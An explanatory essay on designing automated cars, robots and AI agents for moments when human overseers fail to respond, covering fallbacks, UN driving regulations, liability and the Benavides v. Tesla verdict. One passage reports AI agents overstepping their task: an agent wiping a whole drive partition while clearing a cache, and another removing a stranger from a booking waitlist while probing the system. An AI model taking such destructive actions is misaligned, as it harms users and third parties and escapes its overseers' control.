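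An agent that wants to delete, send or buy something should normally treat silence as refusal. Under Regulation No. 171, the United Nations rule on driver assistance, a car must not start a manoeuvre that needs the driver's confirmation until the driver confirms it. Even then, the car must check that the lane is still clear and that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. In the Oversight Game, by contrast, a request that nobody reviews goes ahead, which is a poor default for anything irreversible.

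An agent can't treat silence as refusal when waiting is also harmful. For example, if an agent tells an engineer that a server's disk is full and the engineer doesn't reply, the server will crash. Somebody should have chosen a default action for the agent beforehand, such as pausing new uploads, which is inconvenient but destroys nothing.

Handing the decision to a second person helps less when both people tend to be unavailable at the same times. If two engineers each answer within ten minutes 80% of the time, and independently of each other, at least one will answer 96% of the time. But at three in the morning both are probably asleep, so the actual rate is lower. A colleague in another time zone would be a better backup.

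Many jobs have a reversible step that provides most of the benefit. An agent clearing out old customer accounts can hide them tonight and delete them only when somebody agrees. If it hides the wrong account, the customer will complain and the company can restore it in a minute.

But agents can misjudge what is reversible. Wang and colleagues describe how Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what a booking system would let it do, and then couldn't restore the person's place. An agent can undo an action only if whatever it needs to do so still exists, so designers have to ensure that in advance.

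The undo also has to last long enough for someone to notice the error. A company that checks its accounts monthly could take 31 days to notice that an agent has deleted some invoices. Backups kept for only a week would be useless by then. This matters most for errors that nobody notices at first, the largest of the four groups in the incident study.

*Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) describes another option. The robot predicts whether it can safely do what the person asked, and if it can't, it proposes the most similar goal that it can reach. For example, when a user asks for a red bowl that the robot would fail to grasp, it offers to fetch the brown one. The team tested this only in simulation. This is a good way to avoid a bare refusal, but the person still has to answer the proposal, so the robot also needs a fallback in case they don't.

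### The lane-keeping rule, second by second

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) combines several of these fallbacks. It covers cars that drive themselves within their lane on motorway-type roads. The first version took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists several further amendments proposed in 2025, so manufacturers should check for a newer text.

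Suppose the driver falls asleep at 130 km/h (about 36 m/s). In the table, the car is assumed to wait as long as the regulation allows before asking the driver to take over, and again before escalating the request. It then begins to stop as early as the regulation allows, braking at 4 m/s².

| Time since the last signs that the driver was available | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
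| 0 to 30 s | Looks for at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls | 1.1 km |
| 30 s | Warns the driver | 1.1 km |
| 45 s | Asks the driver to take over and suspends entertainment on its screens | 1.6 km |
| 49 s | Escalates the request | 1.8 km |
| 55 s | Switches on the hazard lights and starts to slow | 2.0 km |
| 64 s | Comes to a standstill | 2.1 km |

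The car travels more than two kilometres with a sleeping driver. This can be safe because the car keeps driving itself. While it waits for the driver to respond, it must stay in its lane and brake for other vehicles. A driver who wakes up can take over at any point, including during the final slowdown.

The sequence also works for drivers who are awake but slow. In the earlier estimate, about one in a hundred older drivers who had been reading needed more than ten seconds to take over. For these drivers, the car begins to stop by itself.

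The most useful part of the regulation concerns events that the car knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway. The car must ask early enough that it could still come to a standstill before the event if the driver never responded. With speed $v$, waiting time $w$ and braking $b$, the distance it needs is

$$d = vw + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 130 km/h, a car that waits ten seconds for the driver to take over and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 361 + 163 = 524 metres to stop. If it asks the driver with less distance than that left, safety depends on the driver responding.

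A car can't use this sequence for an obstacle it detects late. If it first detects a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead, it would reach the lorry in about four seconds, so it has to brake at once, at about 4.3 m/s², instead of waiting for a person as Uber's software did in Tempe. The regulation therefore makes the car's top speed depend on how far its sensors can reliably detect things.

A similar sequence protects supervised cars much less. Regulation No. 171 also requires the car to come to a safe stop if the driver stays unavailable after the warnings. But a supervised car still depends on its driver during the warnings, as the Ford did in San Antonio. In an earlier crash that Wang and colleagues include, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry after seven visual and six audible warnings. The driver's hands had been on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes.

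### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes the same kind of hazard as the Honda in San Antonio. The lane-keeping rule requires manufacturers to choose the least risky place to stop. A car that can change lanes by itself should head for somewhere like the hard shoulder, but one that can't will stop in its own lane with its hazard lights on.

Even the better version shifts some of the sleeping driver's burden to other drivers. During an ordinary lane change, the car must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s². During an emergency stop of this kind, the limit rises to 3.7 m/s². The higher limit is reasonable, since slightly harder braking is better than a stopped car in a fast lane.

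Household robots have a similar problem with whatever they are holding. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees.

The gentler stop takes 0.14 seconds longer, and in that time a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers another 22 centimetres. If the robot is carrying hot tea and hasn't left that extra distance, it must either hit the person or scald them. It could have avoided both by slowing down when it entered the room.

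Stopping halfway can do damage in software too. If an agent is moving a shop's orders from one database to another and stops in the middle, some orders may be in both places and others in neither. The agent should move them in small batches that each leave the shop working, so that it can safely stop after any batch.

In all these cases, the agent has to have a safe fallback ready before it depends on a person. A designer can check this by asking, for each step of the job, what would happen if nobody responded. If the answer is a spill, a crash or a half-moved database, the agent shouldn't reach that step without a fallback.

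### Whether taking over removes people's control

An agent that steps in when a person does not act will sometimes override someone who had good reasons for what they were doing. The person may have seen that nothing is wrong. The best evidence of this risk is the 737 MAX, whose pilots had to counteract MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software.

Oh and colleagues tested whether a safety filter can step in without making people feel they have lost control. Their 83 participants drove in a realistic racing simulator for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with one of two filters or none, then five more minutes without help.

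Both filters used the same learned estimate of how close the car was to an unavoidable crash or exit from the track. The last-resort filter did nothing until the safety margin reached zero, then took full control. The gentler filter let the margin shrink by at most 30% in a single step. When the driver's input would have broken that limit, the filter tried 2,000 blends of that input and the safe one, and chose the blend within the limit that was closest to the driver's input.

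| | Last-resort filter | Gentler filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent changing the driver's input | 19.7% | 30.3% |
| Average size of the change | 0.305 | 0.184 |

The gentler filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter but made smaller changes. Drivers who used it had almost no failures, significantly fewer than unaided drivers, though the difference in collisions alone could have been due to chance. They felt more in control than drivers with the last-resort filter and not significantly less in control than unaided drivers.

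This is encouraging for cars, where early, slight corrections seem both safe and tolerable. However, these drivers felt in control even though the filter was altering their input nearly a third of the time. They probably didn't mind because the filter was designed to keep the car on the track, which was also their goal. They were also in a simulator, with no real danger or physical motion.

The result would transfer badly to a coding agent. A user who discovered that her agent had quietly altered 30% of her commands would be right to get rid of it, however small the changes were, because she needs to know exactly what ran. A digital agent can nearly always pause and explain, so it has much less excuse for correcting people silently.

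The worry about control is strongest when an agent uses a person's silence to do more than anyone agreed to, and much weaker when it carries out a fallback that people chose beforehand and then gives control back. Under the lane-keeping rule, the driver can override the car throughout. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off, and the car may not move again until somebody drives it. A sleeping driver isn't controlling the car, so the system takes no control away from them, and what happens also matters to the people in the cars behind.

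Reliable fallbacks may also make people less careful. In the racing study, both groups that had used a filter got slower when they lost it, while the unaided drivers kept improving. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and lap times are a poor measure of care. But a driver who knows that the car will always stop by itself has less reason to stay awake. The lane-keeping rule mildly deters this by preventing the driver from using the system after an emergency stop until the engine has been restarted.

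## Who answers for the harm when a person failed to prevent it

When a person doesn't step in and the fallback also fails, someone may get hurt, and a court, an employer or the public then has to decide who answers for the harm. Developers and overseers expect such decisions after accidents, so the way courts make them affects how much care each side takes beforehand.

### Blaming the nearest person

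A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can play a similar role, taking the blame for what a system did even though they had limited control over it. She studied several well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, says a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

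In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had power, not whether it had closed, so the operators thought it was shut. They then cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse. If investigators had stopped at "operator error", they would have left the misleading light in place.

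*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and Porter, 2024) warns of a similar problem in medicine. A liability sink is a person who becomes legally liable for a system's mistakes because they had the last chance to catch them. Suppose a hospital gives a doctor one minute to check each dose that an AI system recommends. The developer and the hospital had months to test the system, but if the doctor approves a dangerous dose, the patient's lawyers may well pursue her first.

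Carmakers once made the same kind of argument. *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts how the industry blamed crashes on individual recklessness until Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* challenged that view. Careless drivers did cause crashes, but that didn't justify leaving out seat belts.

### How people divide blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.

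Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* that participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was.

The two results are compatible, because people may judge a machine strictly when it drives alone and leniently when a careless person sits behind the wheel. If so, a company can reduce the blame it faces by keeping a person in the car, even if that person prevents very few crashes. Both results come from short written scenarios, though, and a jury that hears weeks of evidence may decide differently.

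### When the overseer was careless

Some overseers deserve blame, such as the operator in the Tempe crash, who was streaming a television programme instead of watching the road. Arizona prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

If the operator had faced no consequences, other operators would have had less reason to put their phones away. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends generally assuming that the people who run a system act in good faith and make the best judgements they can. That assumption is a good starting point for an investigator looking for design faults, but it is hard to apply to an operator who was watching television.

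The outcome was still lopsided. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, even though the company had chosen to switch off the car's own automatic brakes and delay emergency braking. The operator's carelessness doesn't make those decisions any better. She could probably have prevented the death, so she fits Elish's description less well than the operators at Three Mile Island do, but she was the only person convicted for it.

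### What the law lets people expect of each other

Courts mostly look back at harm that has already happened, but some legal ideas also help with deciding beforehand what to expect of people.

Under the principle of trust in German, Austrian and Swiss traffic law, a driver who has priority may assume that a car waiting in a side road will stay there, and doesn't have to slow down at every junction in case one pulls out. The driver loses this protection when there are signs that the other person won't follow the rules, such as the waiting car starting to roll forward. Drivers must also take extra care around children and visibly frail people. Drivers who break the rules themselves usually can't rely on the principle.

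This default is sensible for an automated car, because people nearly always wait at junctions, but it suits approval prompts badly. The testers in the Claude Code trial approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so even before the first prompt appears, a developer has a sign that users won't catch such commands.

Comparative fault is a rule for dividing damages. If a jury values an injury at $1 million and finds the injured person 20% at fault, she receives $800,000. Juries can also divide fault among several people or companies that caused the harm.

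These percentages are shares of fault, so they add up to 100%. They are easy to misread as each party's chance of preventing the harm, but those chances don't have to add up to 100%. If a driver could have avoided a crash by looking up and the carmaker could have avoided it with better brakes, either could have prevented all of it. A verdict that the driver was two-thirds at fault therefore doesn't mean that drivers will prevent two-thirds of such crashes.

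### Foreseeable lapses

Under US negligence law, defendants are liable only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. When an AI agent relies on a person to prevent harm, foreseeability depends largely on whether the developer should have expected that person to fail.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that courts should ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, such as physical injury from an agent that malfunctions, pursues the wrong goal or falls into the wrong hands. Developers may argue instead that nobody could have predicted exactly what their agent did. In Abungu's example, an agent that controls devices in a home switches on the stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. The developer might never have imagined that sequence of events.

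The argument rests on what Abungu calls abstraction choices. Developers choose designs that perform well but are hard to interpret, and they choose to let agents act without direct control. Abungu argues that it would be unfair for developers to escape liability because of unpredictability they built in. They still chose to release these systems even if, as they could reply, no interpretable system of similar ability exists.

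Abungu's proposal has three parts. Courts should:

- keep existing law where it already treats injured people favourably on foreseeability
- use broad categories of harm when deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care at all
- look closely at the facts when deciding whether the developer broke that duty, and whether the harm was too remote.

The last part is necessary because nearly any accident is foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough. The description "an agent may hurt somebody" covers the stove case, but it also covers a freak accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

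The proposal covers only personal injury, so it wouldn't help PocketOS, which lost data. It also excludes tools that need constant supervision, because it concerns highly autonomous agents. But its reasoning extends easily to human lapses. A developer can predict that some users will approve dangerous commands without reading them, especially once it has measured how often this happens, even if it can't predict which users, which commands, or why.

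### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The car hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

The evidence against the driver was strong. He would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and that the driver was better placed than Tesla to do so in the last five seconds.

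But Tesla had much longer than five seconds. In the three months the driver owned the car, it locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often got round this by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. On the final trip, he had already been locked out once and was one warning chime away from a second lockout. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company didn't train him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Under the principle of trust, 23 lockouts would be a very clear sign that this driver would not do his part.

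The manual warned that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on a two-lane country road. The car also detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but neither braked nor sounded a warning. According to one of the plaintiffs' experts, it detected the stop sign from 61 metres away, which is 2.2 seconds at 62 mph. To stop at the sign, the car would have had to brake immediately at about 6.3 m/s², which is possible on a dry road. A driver who needed the average 2.14 seconds to take over would have reached the sign before slowing down much.

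Tesla replied that it had designed the emergency brakes for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. The driver was also pressing the accelerator, and the two sides disagreed about whether that had disabled the automatic braking.

Tesla argued before the trial that the driver was the only legal cause of the crash. The judge disagreed, because an injury can have several causes and a defendant's conduct doesn't have to be the main one. The driver had testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely, but he had also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car. So a person can accept full responsibility for a task and still misunderstand what it requires.

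In August 2025 the jury found the driver 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owes roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The driver had already settled with the plaintiffs. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 and rejected Tesla's claim that the driver deserved all the blame.

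Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict, or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the losses. The cap would cut the total from about $243 million to about $170 million. No ruling has appeared since.

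Business groups supported Tesla too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that manufacturers don't have to make products foolproof. It warns that carmakers will leave out safety technology if including some makes them liable for not including more. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

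The Chamber is right that some of the missing features had drawbacks, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will have more false alarms. But that objection doesn't apply to suspending a driver after repeated lockouts or to keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads. General Motors already limited its system to suitable roads in 2019, and according to the court's order, a Tesla expert admitted that Tesla could have done the same.

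It also matters who was hurt. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon was a bystander who had no control over the car and had never agreed to supervise it, so the driver's carelessness is no reason to deny her family compensation.

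### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost, because that party then has a reason to avoid them. Suppose a driver-assistance system sometimes fails to detect stopped cars. Without precautions, each car with the system has a one in 1,000 chance per year of a crash that does $400,000 of damage, so the expected harm is $400 per car per year.

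The driver can put their phone out of reach, which costs $10 a year in inconvenience and halves the risk. They can instead watch the road constantly for 300 hours a year, which costs $150 in effort and prevents 75% of crashes. For $60 a year, the carmaker can fit better automatic brakes, which prevent 90%. The table assumes the precautions fail independently.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm left | Total |
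|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Phone away | $10 | $200 | $210 |
| Constant attention | $150 | $100 | $250 |
| Better brakes | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| Better brakes and constant attention | $210 | $10 | $220 |
| Better brakes and phone away | $70 | $20 | $90 |

The brakes cost less than half as much as constant attention and prevent more crashes. Once the car has them, constant attention costs another $150 and saves only $30. Putting the phone away is still worthwhile, because it costs $10 and saves $20. The cheapest arrangement therefore relies mostly on the brakes and requires the driver only to put the phone away.

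The liability rule affects whether anyone chooses this arrangement. If drivers always pay for crashes, the carmaker saves $60 by leaving out the brakes. Buyers could insist on them, but only if they know what the standard brakes will miss. If the carmaker always pays, drivers have less reason to put their phones away, though they still care about their own safety.

A fixed split can fail too. Suppose that drivers always pay for 67% of the harm and the carmaker pays for 33%. If drivers already put their phones away, the brakes cut the expected harm from $200 to $20, which saves the carmaker about $59. The brakes cost $60, so the drivers' care removes the carmaker's financial reason to install them.

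Courts can avoid this problem by basing the shares on who skipped a worthwhile precaution. If the driver's phone is away and the car lacks the brakes, only the carmaker is at fault. It faces the full $200, so spending $60 on the brakes is the better choice. If the car has the brakes and the driver is holding a phone, only the driver is at fault. They face $40 of expected harm and can avoid liability by putting the phone away, which costs them $10. Comparative fault is meant to work like this, though juries seldom have such exact figures.

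Who can most easily prevent a crash also depends on how far away it is. Five seconds before the crash in Key Largo, it was the driver, who only had to look up and brake. A month earlier, it was probably Tesla, which could have changed its software to suspend his access to Autopilot.

### Whether liability justifies relying on a person

A developer might argue, with some justification, that an agent can rely on people because the law holds them to their duties. Fines and lawsuits can influence decisions such as whether to drink before driving, pick up a phone or tape over a robot's sensor. Professionals who could lose their licence have a further reason to be careful. If agents ignored legal duties completely, they would have to treat every car stopped at a red light as about to move.

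But liability can't make people do what they aren't able to do. No penalty will let a worker pull her hand away from a robot faster than she can react, or let a driver watch an uneventful road for hours without losing concentration. The driver in San Antonio was risking his own life, which ought to be a stronger incentive than a lawsuit, and he still didn't brake.

If liability improves people's behaviour, measurements will show the improvement. Suppose drivers catch 50 of every 100 dangerous mistakes, and stricter penalties raise this to 60. An engineer can then assume that drivers will stop 60. The other 40 still cause harm, even if a court holds the driver answerable for every one.

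Liability is more useful for compensating people afterwards, but that works only if the liable person can pay. In the Benavides case, the driver's share of the losses was about $86 million. Few drivers have that much money or insurance, and Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. A company that leaves a safety burden to individuals may therefore leave injured people without full compensation.

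The people involved also need evidence of what the machine did. Electrek reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. *AI Arriving?*, an article by the British law firm Capsticks, notes that a revised European Union directive on product liability, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, gives people harmed by AI in healthcare stronger rights to disclosure. Those rights belong to the injured patient, but a doctor whom the hospital blames for the same mistake may need the records just as much.

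An agent should base its decisions on how likely the person is to act, regardless of what the law requires of them. For example, an automated car with a green light should brake, if it safely can, when it detects another car about to run the red, even though the other driver would be at fault for a crash.
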